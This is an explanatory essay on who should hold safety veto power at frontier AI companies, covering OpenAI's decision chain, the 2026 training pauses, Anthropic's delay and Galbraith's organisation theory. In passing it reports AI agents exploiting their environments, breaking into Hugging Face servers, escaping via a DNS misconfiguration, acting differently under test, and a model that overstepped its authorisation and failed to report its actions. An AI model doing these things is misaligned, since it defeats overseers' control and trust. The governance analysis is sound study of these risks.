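# Where safety veto authority should sit within organisations developing advanced AI

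## What is a safety veto, and which decisions would it cover?

A safety veto is the power to stop a company from training, using or releasing an AI model on safety grounds, even when others in the company want to go ahead. The work then cannot proceed until the person who used the veto lifts it or a higher authority lawfully overrides it. Safety vetoes matter most at the few companies that build the most capable models, because these companies now describe some of their models as dangerous without strong safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI placed its model Astra at the "Critical" level of its own cybersecurity scale. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model at that level can, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

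### Veto, sign-off and advice

Much of what companies call safety oversight is advisory review, an assessment that the decision-maker must hear but may reject. One example is OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose members come from several departments. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the company's policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. Under its April 2025 edition, the group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The group may have great influence, but under these rules it cannot stop a model by itself.

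A sign-off is a required approval, so anyone who can withhold one holds a veto. If a launch cannot go ahead without the security chief's signature, for example, the security chief can block it by not signing. A required sign-off also holds up a project when nobody acts, whereas a power to object stops a project only if someone uses it.

An override is a decision by a higher authority to proceed despite a veto. Risk acceptance is a formal decision to proceed with the risk that remains after safeguards. Like a veto, it is made by a named person. AI companies have adopted part of this practice. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, then records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold. The framework's definition of severe harm includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or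 does $1 billion of damage. The framework makes two group companies, one in the United States and one in Ireland, responsible for legal compliance, but it does not identify an individual who accepts the risk.

An ordinary employee's right to stop work is narrower than any of these. In many industries, a worker who sees an immediate danger may halt the task, and managers then decide when it restarts. The worker has no say over whether the company should take on the project. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes something close to this right. When automated monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause that activity.

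*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examines the gap between advice and a veto in the context of military uses of AI research. It argues that ethics statements and impact assessments identify risks without giving anyone authority to act on them, and that a record of "due consideration" can take the place of a changed decision. It also includes a small mathematical model in which responsibility is spread over n actors and α is the chance that each further actor coordinates with the rest. The share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is then αⁿ⁻¹/n, or about 13% with the default values of six actors and α = 0.95. The model assumes that a veto raises this share to 100%, so it illustrates the paper's complaint about diffuse responsibility but gives no evidence that a veto fixes the problem.

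Sahoo and colleagues propose something more careful than the model: a veto with triggers defined in advance, a collective decision, a route of appeal and protection against retaliation. They would apply it only to the transfer and deployment of research, not to the research itself. This limit is hard to keep for a company training advanced AI, because some of the danger arises during the research.

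### How a company delegates the power to say no

Shareholders own a company and normally elect its board of directors. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the largest commitments and supervises the rest. Directors usually meet only a few times a year and depend heavily on what management tells them. The chief executive runs the company through line management, the managers responsible for building and shipping the product. Each employee has a reporting line, the chain of managers who decide that person's work, pay and promotion.

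Whoever delegates authority in this arrangement can normally take it back. A chief executive who gives a safety officer a veto by memo can remove it with another memo. A veto written into the board's own rules is harder for the chief executive to cancel, though the board can still change its rules. AI companies sometimes add another layer of authority. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), the board committee that oversees safety decisions at OpenAI belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, a separate body from the operating company.

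### The points at which someone could say no

OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each of the two transitions. Someone could also block other decisions during and after these stages. The available evidence and what would be lost by stopping differ from one decision to the next.

Before a large training run starts, there is no model to test. A veto at this point would rest on forecasts drawn from the plan for data and computing power, experience with the previous model, and results from smaller runs. An early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of three companies' policies by the AI evaluation organisation METR, listed the usual times for testing as during training, before deployment and after deployment. Vetoing the start of a run would waste less work than a later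 veto, because the company would not yet have used the computing time, but staff and reserved machines would stand idle while competitors carried on.

Once reinforcement learning is under way, the evidence comes from the model itself. Developers let the model attempt tasks and reward it for success, but the rewards can teach it unwanted behaviour. An OpenAI investigation, reported in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), found a run in which AI agents (models that act through software tools) increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their proper tools were missing or broken, and some were rewarded for it. A model that looked acceptable when a run began may not look acceptable a week later, which is a reason to treat continuing the run as a separate decision. OpenAI now tracks signs of misbehaviour from step to step and uses them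 in deciding whether to continue or modify a run, according to its *How we measure alignment*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further, saying that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls a full safety case an aspiration for now.

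Stopping a run is quick. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese press report on OpenAI's controls, puts the time from the stop command to the end of model output at 35 seconds in research work. Resuming takes much longer. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that one halt to the training of OpenAI's most advanced models lasted 11 days. Gathering good enough evidence to justify a stop also requires computing power. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models.

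Risky tests are an awkward case because they are supposed to supply the evidence for deciding on a veto. To learn whether a model can break into computer systems, testers give it tools and ask it to try. Refusing the test saves little money and leaves the company unaware of what its model can do. One round of testing does not settle that question either, since OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on what the model may later do. A broad halt can also delay safety research. When OpenAI moved paused work to more secure environments in August 2026, it prioritised safety and alignment work.

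Internal deployment means using a model inside the company that built it, often before public release. Staff can then connect it to the internet and to the company's messages, code and infrastructure, as IT之家 reported of OpenAI. Test results exist by this point, but they can miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that appeared only during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, after which the company paused access. Stopping deployment at this stage deprives the company's researchers of a tool, and their work may be what the company most wants to speed up.

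Decision-makers have the most evidence at public release, including test results, findings from outside testers and some experience of internal use. This evidence is still imperfect because a model may recognise a test and behave differently. OpenAI found that some models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what its researchers would have guessed. By this stage, everyone can also see the commercial cost of a veto in delayed sales and possibly lost customers. But there are usually options between full release and none. When OpenAI announced Astra's release, it planned to limit the model's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers at first.

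A company deciding whether to withdraw a released model has evidence from actual use and misuse. For models covered by EU law, OpenAI undertakes to update its published risk report where appropriate if it has good grounds to think that the basis for accepting the risk no longer holds. Part of the burden of withdrawal falls on customers who have built products on the model. If the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, it cannot recall the copies. If a safety reviewer must sign off on a release, their indecision delays it, but indecision about withdrawal leaves the model in use.

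### Why a veto over release comes too late

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that focusing on release leaves out a large part of the risk. Release is the obvious place for a veto because that is when outsiders first get access to a model, but the most advanced systems exist first inside the companies that develop them. Companies have a strong reason to use these systems internally, since a system that can do the work of AI researchers helps the leading company pull further ahead. For the same competitive reasons, a company may hold its best systems back from customers and may never release some of them. A veto over release would never apply to those unreleased systems, however much work they did inside the company.

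Stix and colleagues are most concerned about two dangers, neither of which requires a public release. A company might unknowingly put a "scheming" system, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, to work on building its successors, where it could gain access and resources unnoticed. A company could also accumulate great economic and political power without outsiders knowing. Stix and colleagues therefore want companies to test systems for scheming before using them internally, and to set rules on who may use them and under what conditions, with a dedicated board to oversee these decisions.

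It is hard for outsiders to judge how urgent this is. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that little is known about how companies use their systems internally, and that no public evidence shows how closely that use is scrutinised. Their threat scenarios are arguments about future systems. But models have already caused harm before release. According to Axios, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and ran their own code on 41 of its production servers. The main driver was a research model that OpenAI kept for internal use.

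Requiring approval only before staff start using a model for their work would not have prevented the harm in that case either, because the harm came from a test. Somebody also needs power over tests and training runs.

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues found that governance of internal deployment "appears absent". OpenAI now requires a review before a model enters internal use, so on paper that no longer describes the company, but its rules still differ by stage. The 2025 edition of the *Preparedness Framework* required sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model at the "High" level, but it required safeguards during development, regardless of release plans, only at the "Critical" level. The *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to internally deployed models only in some cases, and then only to the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The scope of a rule can also depend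 on what "deploy" means. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 American and European legal texts, passed and proposed, and concluded that in most of them the word could cover more than public release. A company that grants someone a veto over "deployment" without defining the term risks a dispute over what the veto covers when that person tries to use it.

There is a serious case against making the internal gate too strict. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, and that limited, monitored use let it find problems before it widened access. A veto holder who blocked all internal use would lose that evidence and might then have to judge a public release with less information. This is a good reason to let the veto holder approve a small trial with conditions rather than ban internal use outright. The trial would still need approval, since it is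 only limited and monitored if somebody can insist on the limits.

### Who could hold it

The chief executive could keep the veto as part of the general power to run the company. A safety officer could hold it, with a reporting line that bypasses the managers who build and ship the models. A committee could hold it, with members from departments such as research, security, legal and product. The board could reserve the decision for itself or give it to a few of its directors. An outside body, such as a regulator or an independent evaluator, could hold it if the company or the law gave that body the power to block as well as to inspect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI granted access to four independent evaluators.

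## Who can stop a model at the leading AI companies today?

OpenAI's published rules give the chief executive the final decision on a model, with advice from the company's safety specialists. Only the board can reverse that decision. It is harder to tell who decides at other companies. Researchers who compared the safety policies of twelve AI companies in 2025 found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work on safety grounds in 2026, so some of what they wrote can be compared with what they did.

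### OpenAI's decision chain on paper

Before OpenAI deploys a model that its *Preparedness Framework* covers, staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group judges whether the model has reached the High or the Critical level in any of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the ability to speed up AI research. A second document, the Safeguards Report, describes the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, how well that protection works and how much risk remains.

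OpenAI gives the group three possible responses to the Safeguards Report. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and recommend stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI also wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm, which discourages the group from rejecting a release outright.

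These recommendations go to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership decides whether to deploy and accepts the remaining risk. OpenAI states that the group has no ability to "filibuster", so leadership can decide without the group's input or sign-off. One sensible reason for this is that a committee that can block by staying silent can delay an urgent safety fix as easily as a dangerous launch. But OpenAI makes no exception for models at the Critical level, where the case for waiting is strongest.

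The table sets out the chain in the April 2025 edition of the framework.

| Person or body | Part in the decision | Who appoints them | Who can set their decision aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Assesses capabilities and safeguards, then recommends | The chief executive or a delegate, for one-year terms | The chief executive or a delegate |
| Chair of the group | Makes any final decision that the group needs | The chief executive or a delegate; OpenAI expects the post to rotate | The chief executive or a delegate |
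| Chief executive or a delegate | Decides whether to proceed and accepts the remaining risk | The board normally appoints the chief executive, who names any delegate | The board |
| Board's Safety and Security Committee | Reviews decisions and can demand reports | Not specified in the framework | Not specified in the framework |
| Full board | May reverse a decision or order a different course | Not specified in the framework | Nobody named in the framework |

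Leadership also chooses the members of the group that advises it and may reappoint them when their one-year terms end. A member who had recommended against several launches could therefore stay on only with the support of the person whose plans those recommendations had disrupted. The rules create this dependence whether or not anyone has exploited it.

The group does decide a few things itself. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, and it makes the final decision when staff are unsure whether the framework covers a model. That decision can matter as much as any later recommendation, because a model outside the framework never goes through the process that leads to one.

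OpenAI's rule for models at the Critical level comes closest to an automatic stop. The company commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The rule applies without anyone having to object, but OpenAI writes the standard for ending the halt. It can also change the rule through its usual process, in which the group recommends and leadership decides. If a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. To do so, it must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and remain more protective than the competitor.

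That leaves the board as the only body in the chain that can stop a model against the chief executive's wishes. Under OpenAI's wording, the committee can review decisions and require information, while the full board may reverse them. OpenAI does not commit leadership to wait for either before a launch, so a reversal might come only after the model was in use. The board also has to know that there is a decision to reverse. OpenAI promises the committee "visibility into processes", but a director who does not know that the advisory group objected may not know what to ask for.

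### What changed in 2026

The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, left this chain in place. For details of who governs deployment, it refers to the appendix of the *Preparedness Framework* that contains the chain. When it announced the new document, OpenAI (2026) called the older framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

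It did add a second board, that of OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose directors oversee the risks that the framework covers for the purposes of EU law. OpenAI does not specify whether they could stop a release in Europe that the American parent wanted, and a parent company can normally replace the directors of its subsidiary. The new framework also lets the Safety Advisory Group, the chief information security officer and the general counsel, among others, propose changes to it. The company's lawyers oversee the process. Material changes then go to the board's safety committee and to the Irish directors "for oversight", wording that does not require their approval, and OpenAI publishes its reasons within 30 days.

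Under the new framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels without further measures that reduce the risk sufficiently. This commitment is firmer than anything in the old chain, but it still depends on the same people judging whether the risk is acceptable.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said the document, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. The warning about Astra came before that update, so OpenAI had to respond to a possible Critical model under rules it already considered out of date.

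The changes reported in August were to technical requirements, mainly new monitoring. In late September, OpenAI said it was still working on a framework for the safety documentation it wanted before reinforcement learning runs. None of these announcements is reported to have moved the final decision away from the chief executive, and the April 2025 chain appears to be the latest that OpenAI has published. The managers below the chief executive did change. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), the company said its research leaders for the three risk areas all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

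### How the other companies' policies compare

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published policies of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. All six researchers did the work at SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk. They took their criteria from an earlier proposal, led by co-author Siméon Campos, that adapts practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The scores therefore measure how closely each company's written policy matches this team's idea of good practice, and someone with a different idea could rank the companies differently. The team published its reasoning and supporting quotations for all 780 scores, so readers can check them.

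Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median score was 20% for governance, which covers decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture, and transparency. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every governance criterion would score 75%. The gap of 55 percentage points between that score and the median was the widest in the study, compared with 22 points for risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance may be easier to improve because companies can copy arrangements from other industries, whereas some methods of analysing AI risk do not exist yet.

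One criterion is whether a company has an executive risk officer, a senior manager dedicated to risk. Anthropic scored 75% and was the only company to describe a similar post in detail. It calls this person the Responsible Scaling Officer, after its Responsible Scaling Policy. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it. The median score was 0%, and Stelling and colleagues do not credit Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or OpenAI with such a post. Seven of the twelve companies also scored 0% on involving internal auditors, who could have checked whether managers followed their company's policy.

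Anthropic's high score is evidence that it has a defined officer role with described duties. The score doesn't show whether the officer could stop a model when the chief executive wanted to go ahead, which matters most for a veto. An adviser with no power to block a release could also have a detailed job description. A company without an officer of that title could still give a veto to a committee or to its head of security.

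The vague wording of the policies is a more direct problem. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies avoided committing to major steps such as pausing development, using phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". They also found it unclear who made the final decision or could veto it. An outsider therefore cannot work out in advance who would stop a model, or tell afterwards whether the right person decided. This criticism applies less to OpenAI, whose policy states clearly who decides.

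Uncertainty about the science is a reason to keep the wording of triggers flexible, but a much weaker reason not to name the person who decides. Methods of testing and protecting models change quickly, and a company that had fixed every trigger in 2023 might now be following the wrong ones. Stelling and colleagues accept that some discretion may be practical and that low scores may be natural in a young field.

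These documents also have some legal force. California requires large developers to publish such a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own policy, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. Companies that worry about fines therefore have some reason to leave out details such as who makes the decision, because a policy without them is harder to violate.

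The scores date from 2025 and cover written commitments, which, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, may not match what a company does.

### OpenAI's training pause in August 2026

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs and tests to check how its models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns.

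The two main reasons OpenAI gave were the attack on Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the Critical level for cybersecurity. It told reporters that the attack had made the new safeguards more urgent, but that they were not a direct reaction to it.

It is hard to tell from outside whether the halt rule for Critical models played any part, because a decision by leadership would have looked much the same as an application of the rule. Fortune reported that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk, and that the company's policy committed it to a pause at that point. OpenAI's own wording was more cautious. Read strictly, its promise to halt development applied only if Astra had reached the Critical level, and left the choice to leadership if Astra only might have reached it. But the *Frontier Governance Framework* describes OpenAI treating models as over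 a threshold when it could not rule out that they were. By that practice, preliminary evidence should have been enough to trigger the halt.

Two senior staff explained the decision to the press. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said the model that attacked Hugging Face had run without the new monitoring because the company had underestimated what it could do. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, said people could not proceed with their work until the training runs met the new requirements, however long this took.

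The arrangement Glaese describes is closer to a veto than any of the Safety Advisory Group's written powers. If a run must meet a requirement before it restarts, somebody has to sign off that it does. The requirement was monitoring, which Constantin reports examines every token (a small unit of text that a model processes) and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. OpenAI made this monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. The reports identify neither the person who confirms that a run complies nor the person who ordered the pause.

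According to Pachocki, nobody had turned on the monitoring because nobody had judged the model dangerous enough. Even someone with full power to stop the model would have had little reason to do so unless they doubted the estimate of its capabilities.

### The second pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The next pause had a clearer trigger. On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a configuration mistake in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and gained limited internet access. IT之家 reports that OpenAI then urgently stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It is easier to agree on a fast stop after a breach than on one based on a forecast, because there is already evidence of the problem and continuing would leave a known vulnerability open.

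OpenAI later presented this pause as a sacrifice. In an essay, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman described "a real competitive cost" and complained that OpenAI often made safety decisions without knowing whether competitors followed comparable standards, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. The account again refers only to "the company" and does not identify who made the decision.

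On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, after The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision. Jain said publicly that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of its task and its authorisation, or for telling the user what it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). She described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, so OpenAI was holding back an improvement that customers would notice.

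Of the stops in 2026, this one has the best evidence that the concerns came from staff below the leadership. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, attributes the delay to concerns "voiced by its researchers". Neither Beaumont nor CBS News says who made the decision, and several accounts are possible. The researchers may have persuaded Jain, who persuaded Altman. The Safety Advisory Group may have recommended against release, and Altman may have agreed. Or Altman may have delegated the decision, as the framework allows. Jain's role as spokesperson is weak evidence that she decided, because a company would be likely to ask its head of safety to explain a safety decision.

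The reason Jain gave is also hard to place in the published chain. Staying within authorisation is not one of the three areas in which OpenAI sets High and Critical levels. It counts in the framework as evidence about safeguards, because OpenAI may argue that a powerful model is safe partly because it reliably follows instructions. The advisory group could have considered the problem as one of safeguards. But OpenAI may equally have applied a separate standard for product quality and safety, with its own decision-maker. If so, the published chain describes only some of the ways the company can stop a model.

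### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's stop is the only one of these that a chief executive announced personally. In an essay on 30 November, Dario Amodei said the company would delay pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its safety progress by then.

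Amodei said that no incident or specific concern had prompted the decision, which was meant "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to the Associated Press report carried by WPXI. This makes it the clearest precautionary stop of the year. Because the training run had not started, the decision had to rest on a forecast. Some evidence was available from METR, which had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. METR's researchers had seen internal data and interviewed staff.

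The delay was partial, since smaller-scale research continued and would make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic used the delay to move dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, with more than 100 others to follow. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic also introduced an experimental 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use the model for research that makes later models more capable.

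Unlike the delay, the waiting period applies to every such model without anyone having to argue for it, much like a required sign-off that takes two weeks. But Amodei described it as an initial, experimental measure, and it is unclear from the reports who could waive it.

Amodei called the delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It came less than two weeks after Anthropic listed its shares, when a chief executive might expect investors to object to a slower schedule. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Other news may have moved the price, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay, but it is also no evidence that they would punish a company for one.

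Amodei spoke for the company, and the accounts of his essay do not mention any part played by the Responsible Scaling Officer or the board. He presumably supported the delay, but the accounts do not make clear whether he proposed it, accepted someone else's recommendation or needed another person's approval.

OpenAI may have delayed a model in a similar way, though reports of the essay it published the same day differ. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*, writes that OpenAI took "a similar step" with its next flagship model. Free Press Journal mentions only the pause in September, which may be what Deutscher was describing.

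### Has a safety body ever overruled a chief executive?

No safety body is known to have stopped a model against the chief executive's wishes in any of the cases described here. Under OpenAI's published rules, its Safety Advisory Group could not have done so. The board could have, but no account of the 2026 stops reports that it reversed a decision. The record is consistent with chief executives having listened to their safety staff and agreed with them.

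The publicly known pauses are weaker evidence of a working system than they may seem, because almost all of them come from cases in which leadership agreed to stop. If a safety group recommended a stop and the chief executive refused, the model would go ahead and outsiders would see an ordinary launch. The known pauses therefore cannot show how often leadership refuses.

OpenAI's rules make such a refusal visible inside the company. OpenAI documents the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major deployments, but not the group's recommendation. Outsiders would learn far more about the chain from a short statement at each launch of whether leadership followed the group's advice than from another account of a pause,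 and the statement need not reveal dangerous technical detail.

In a November 2026 lawsuit, California alleges that OpenAI's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability, and counts the Hugging Face attack among 80 incidents of "loss of control", according to ITPro. No court has yet tested these allegations. Even if the state proved them, the 2026 pauses could still have been sincere, since a company can neglect a risk for months and then respond seriously to it.

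Outside evaluators now have more access to OpenAI's internal work. The company's agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire offer access to unreleased models, source code, monitoring systems and the staff responsible for them. METR will focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, the kind of work the company held back in August. These evaluators can investigate and report, but ITPro's account doesn't mention any power to stop a run.

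Amodei wants the law to go further. His essay proposes risk assessments before each new model is trained and before it is used internally, and mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations. UA.News reports that, under his plan, a regulator could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. Altman and Brockman also want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Both companies' leaders are asking for limits that would bind their competitors as well as themselves. As far as outsiders can tell, the stops they have made so far were their own decisions.

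## What does Galbraith's theory say about where authority should sit?

A chief executive can give full attention to a few decisions a year like those of 2026, but making them every week would be much harder. Jay Galbraith, an American management researcher and consultant, developed a theory of organisations that explains why. He wrote about companies in general, and asked how much information people need to do a piece of work and who has the time and knowledge to deal with it. His answer gives a reason to let someone below the chief executive stop a model, and helps identify what that person would need for the power to be useful.

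### How uncertain work overloads the top

Galbraith developed the theory from a research project at Boeing in 1967, where he spent two months interviewing and advising staff while the company was building both airliners and space equipment. His 1974 paper, *Organization Design*, explains why a task's uncertainty is related to the form of the organisation that carries it out. It builds on Herbert Simon's work on the limits of human reasoning, which apply to senior managers as much as anyone else.

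Galbraith defines uncertainty as the difference between the information a task requires and the information the organisation already has. When the difference is small, managers can write rules in advance for staff to follow. An employee who meets an exception, a case the rules do not cover, takes it to a manager. If it affects people outside that manager's authority, it goes up another level. This works well while exceptions are rare. More uncertain work produces more exceptions, and the few people at the top receive too many of them.

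In a hypothetical AI company with 2,000 employees, staff run 40 safety tests a week. With a familiar model, two results a week surprise them and go to the chief executive, who needs half a day to understand each one. A new model with unfamiliar abilities produces ten surprising results a week, which would take the chief executive five full working days to understand. The chief executive must then decide late, decide from a summary or let somebody else decide.

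Galbraith argues that if a company does nothing about the overload, its performance drops until the work fits the information it can handle. The company misses deadlines or lowers its standards. An AI company that has announced a launch date may find it easier to shorten the safety review than to move the date.

### Four ways to relieve the overload

Galbraith proposed four remedies. Slack resources and self-contained tasks reduce the information decision-makers must process. Better vertical information systems and lateral relations increase the amount they can process.

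Slack resources are spare time, staff or equipment. One example is Anthropic's 14-day wait after training a frontier model, which gives staff time to study surprising results. A company can also build slack into its standards. If it sets its limit for a dangerous capability well below the level that worries it, staff will face fewer difficult judgements about results near the danger point. Slack causes delay, and sometimes leads to restrictions on a model that was safe.

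A company creates a self-contained task by giving one group all the people it needs. In the invented company, a model team with its own safety tester, security engineer and lawyer could settle most questions without asking another department. But the company would have to hire several specialists of each kind, and its teams might apply different standards. If each team also held the veto over its own model, it would be deciding whether to stop its own work.

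Vertical information systems bring facts to decision-makers sooner or automate routine decisions. OpenAI's monitoring does some of both, since staff can pause an activity after an alarm without first contacting the chief executive. Such a system helps only where it is turned on, and nobody had turned it on for the model that attacked Hugging Face.

Lateral relations let people in different departments make a decision together instead of sending it up to a shared boss. The researcher who trained a model and the tester who found a fault in it usually know more about the fault than the chief executive. But a joint decision requires agreement, and a veto matters most when the two sides cannot agree, so a company that relies on lateral relations still has to settle who prevails when they disagree.

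The theory does not rank these remedies. One company might centralise its decisions and pay for better information systems, while another delegates decisions and builds links between departments, and both could work equally well. A safety veto could therefore sit in any of several places, provided that whoever holds it gets the relevant information in time.

### Why specialists need deliberate links

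Specialists grow apart as they get better at their own work, so their departments do not stay in touch by themselves. In 1967, Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch compared the sales, production and research departments of several companies. Sales dealt with the market, production with the technical and economic side of manufacturing, and research with science. Lawrence and Lorsch called the differences that develop between such departments "differentiation" and the departments' success in working together "integration". According to Talking About Organizations, a podcast about research on organisations, the companies with the best economic results achieved both.

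People who think differently find it harder to cooperate. Safety staff at an AI company focus on rare failures, while product staff hear from customers who want the model now. The company could reduce the friction by hiring safety staff who think like product managers, but it would then lose the warnings it needs from them. It would do better to accept the difference and fund the work of coordinating the two groups. Lawrence and Lorsch measured economic success in existing companies, so their work supports this advice for business performance but gives no direct evidence about accidents.

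Galbraith arranged the possible links as a ladder. Each higher rung costs more of managers' time and builds on the ones below it. In the invented company, the rungs might look like this:

1. **Direct contact:** a safety tester calls the researcher who trained the model.
2. **Liaison role:** one safety engineer has the regular job of carrying questions between safety and research.
3. **Task force:** people from research, security and product work on one problem and then disband.
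4. **Team:** a permanent group handles a problem that keeps returning, such as launch reviews.
5. **Integrating role:** a launch-safety manager coordinates the departments but has to persuade them, because their staff work for someone else.
6. **Managerial linking role:** the same manager gains formal power, for example to approve plans or control part of a budget.
7. **Matrix:** safety engineers answer to two managers, one in safety and one in research.

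The launch-safety manager gains something like a veto only on the sixth rung. A company could also give a veto to a task force or a permanent team, and the choice between them depends partly on how often the same decision comes up.

Galbraith's clients often wanted to install a complex organisation at once, without first building the working relationships it depended on. An AI company could make the same mistake by appointing a safety officer with full power to veto a launch when it has no tester who regularly talks to the researchers. The officer would then hear about problems late and have little to say about how to fix them.

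### Four choices about structure

Galbraith's best-known framework, set out in *The Star Model*, sorts the design choices that managers control into strategy, structure, processes, rewards and people. Strategy sets the company's direction, structure determines where decision-making power sits, and processes carry information. Rewards give employees reasons to act in particular ways, and people policies cover hiring, training and job rotation. Galbraith draws the five as connected points of a star because each has to fit the others.

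Within structure, he distinguishes four dimensions, and each of them poses a choice about a safety veto.

**Specialization** means the number and types of specialist jobs. A company has to decide whether finding hazards is a separate job or part of every researcher's job. Full-time testers get more practice and have no model of their own to defend, but the company then has to pass their findings between groups. In either case, whoever holds the veto needs some specialists of their own, or they will have to rely on the research department's assurance that it has fixed a problem.

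**Shape** is the number of people in the departments at each level, which determines how many levels a company needs. If every manager in the invented company had seven direct subordinates, it would need four levels below the chief executive to fit 2,000 people. With thirteen each, three levels would be enough. The flatter company has one fewer step between a tester and the top, but each manager has almost twice as many people to listen to. A veto holder in a flat company therefore needs some way to hear urgent warnings before other messages.

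**Distribution of power** involves a vertical choice about how high in the company the veto should sit and a lateral choice about which department should have it. Galbraith describes power moving sideways to the department that deals directly with the critical issues. OpenAI's published rules keep the final decision at the top and move little power sideways to the Safety Advisory Group.

Henry Mintzberg's *Structure in 5's* (1980), a synthesis of research on organisation design, similarly distinguishes delegating power to line managers from sharing it with people who are not managers. A chief executive who lets the head of product approve small launches is delegating power to a line manager. Letting a senior safety tester block a launch would share power with a non-manager, and it would take some control away from the managers who build and ship the model.

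**Departmentalization** is how a company groups its staff, such as by function, product or market. An AI developer could have one safety department for all its models or a safety group inside each model's team. One department makes it easier to apply a single standard. Separate groups know their own models better, but if the company wanted the same rules everywhere, somebody outside those groups would have to hold the veto.

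### Four places for the head of safety

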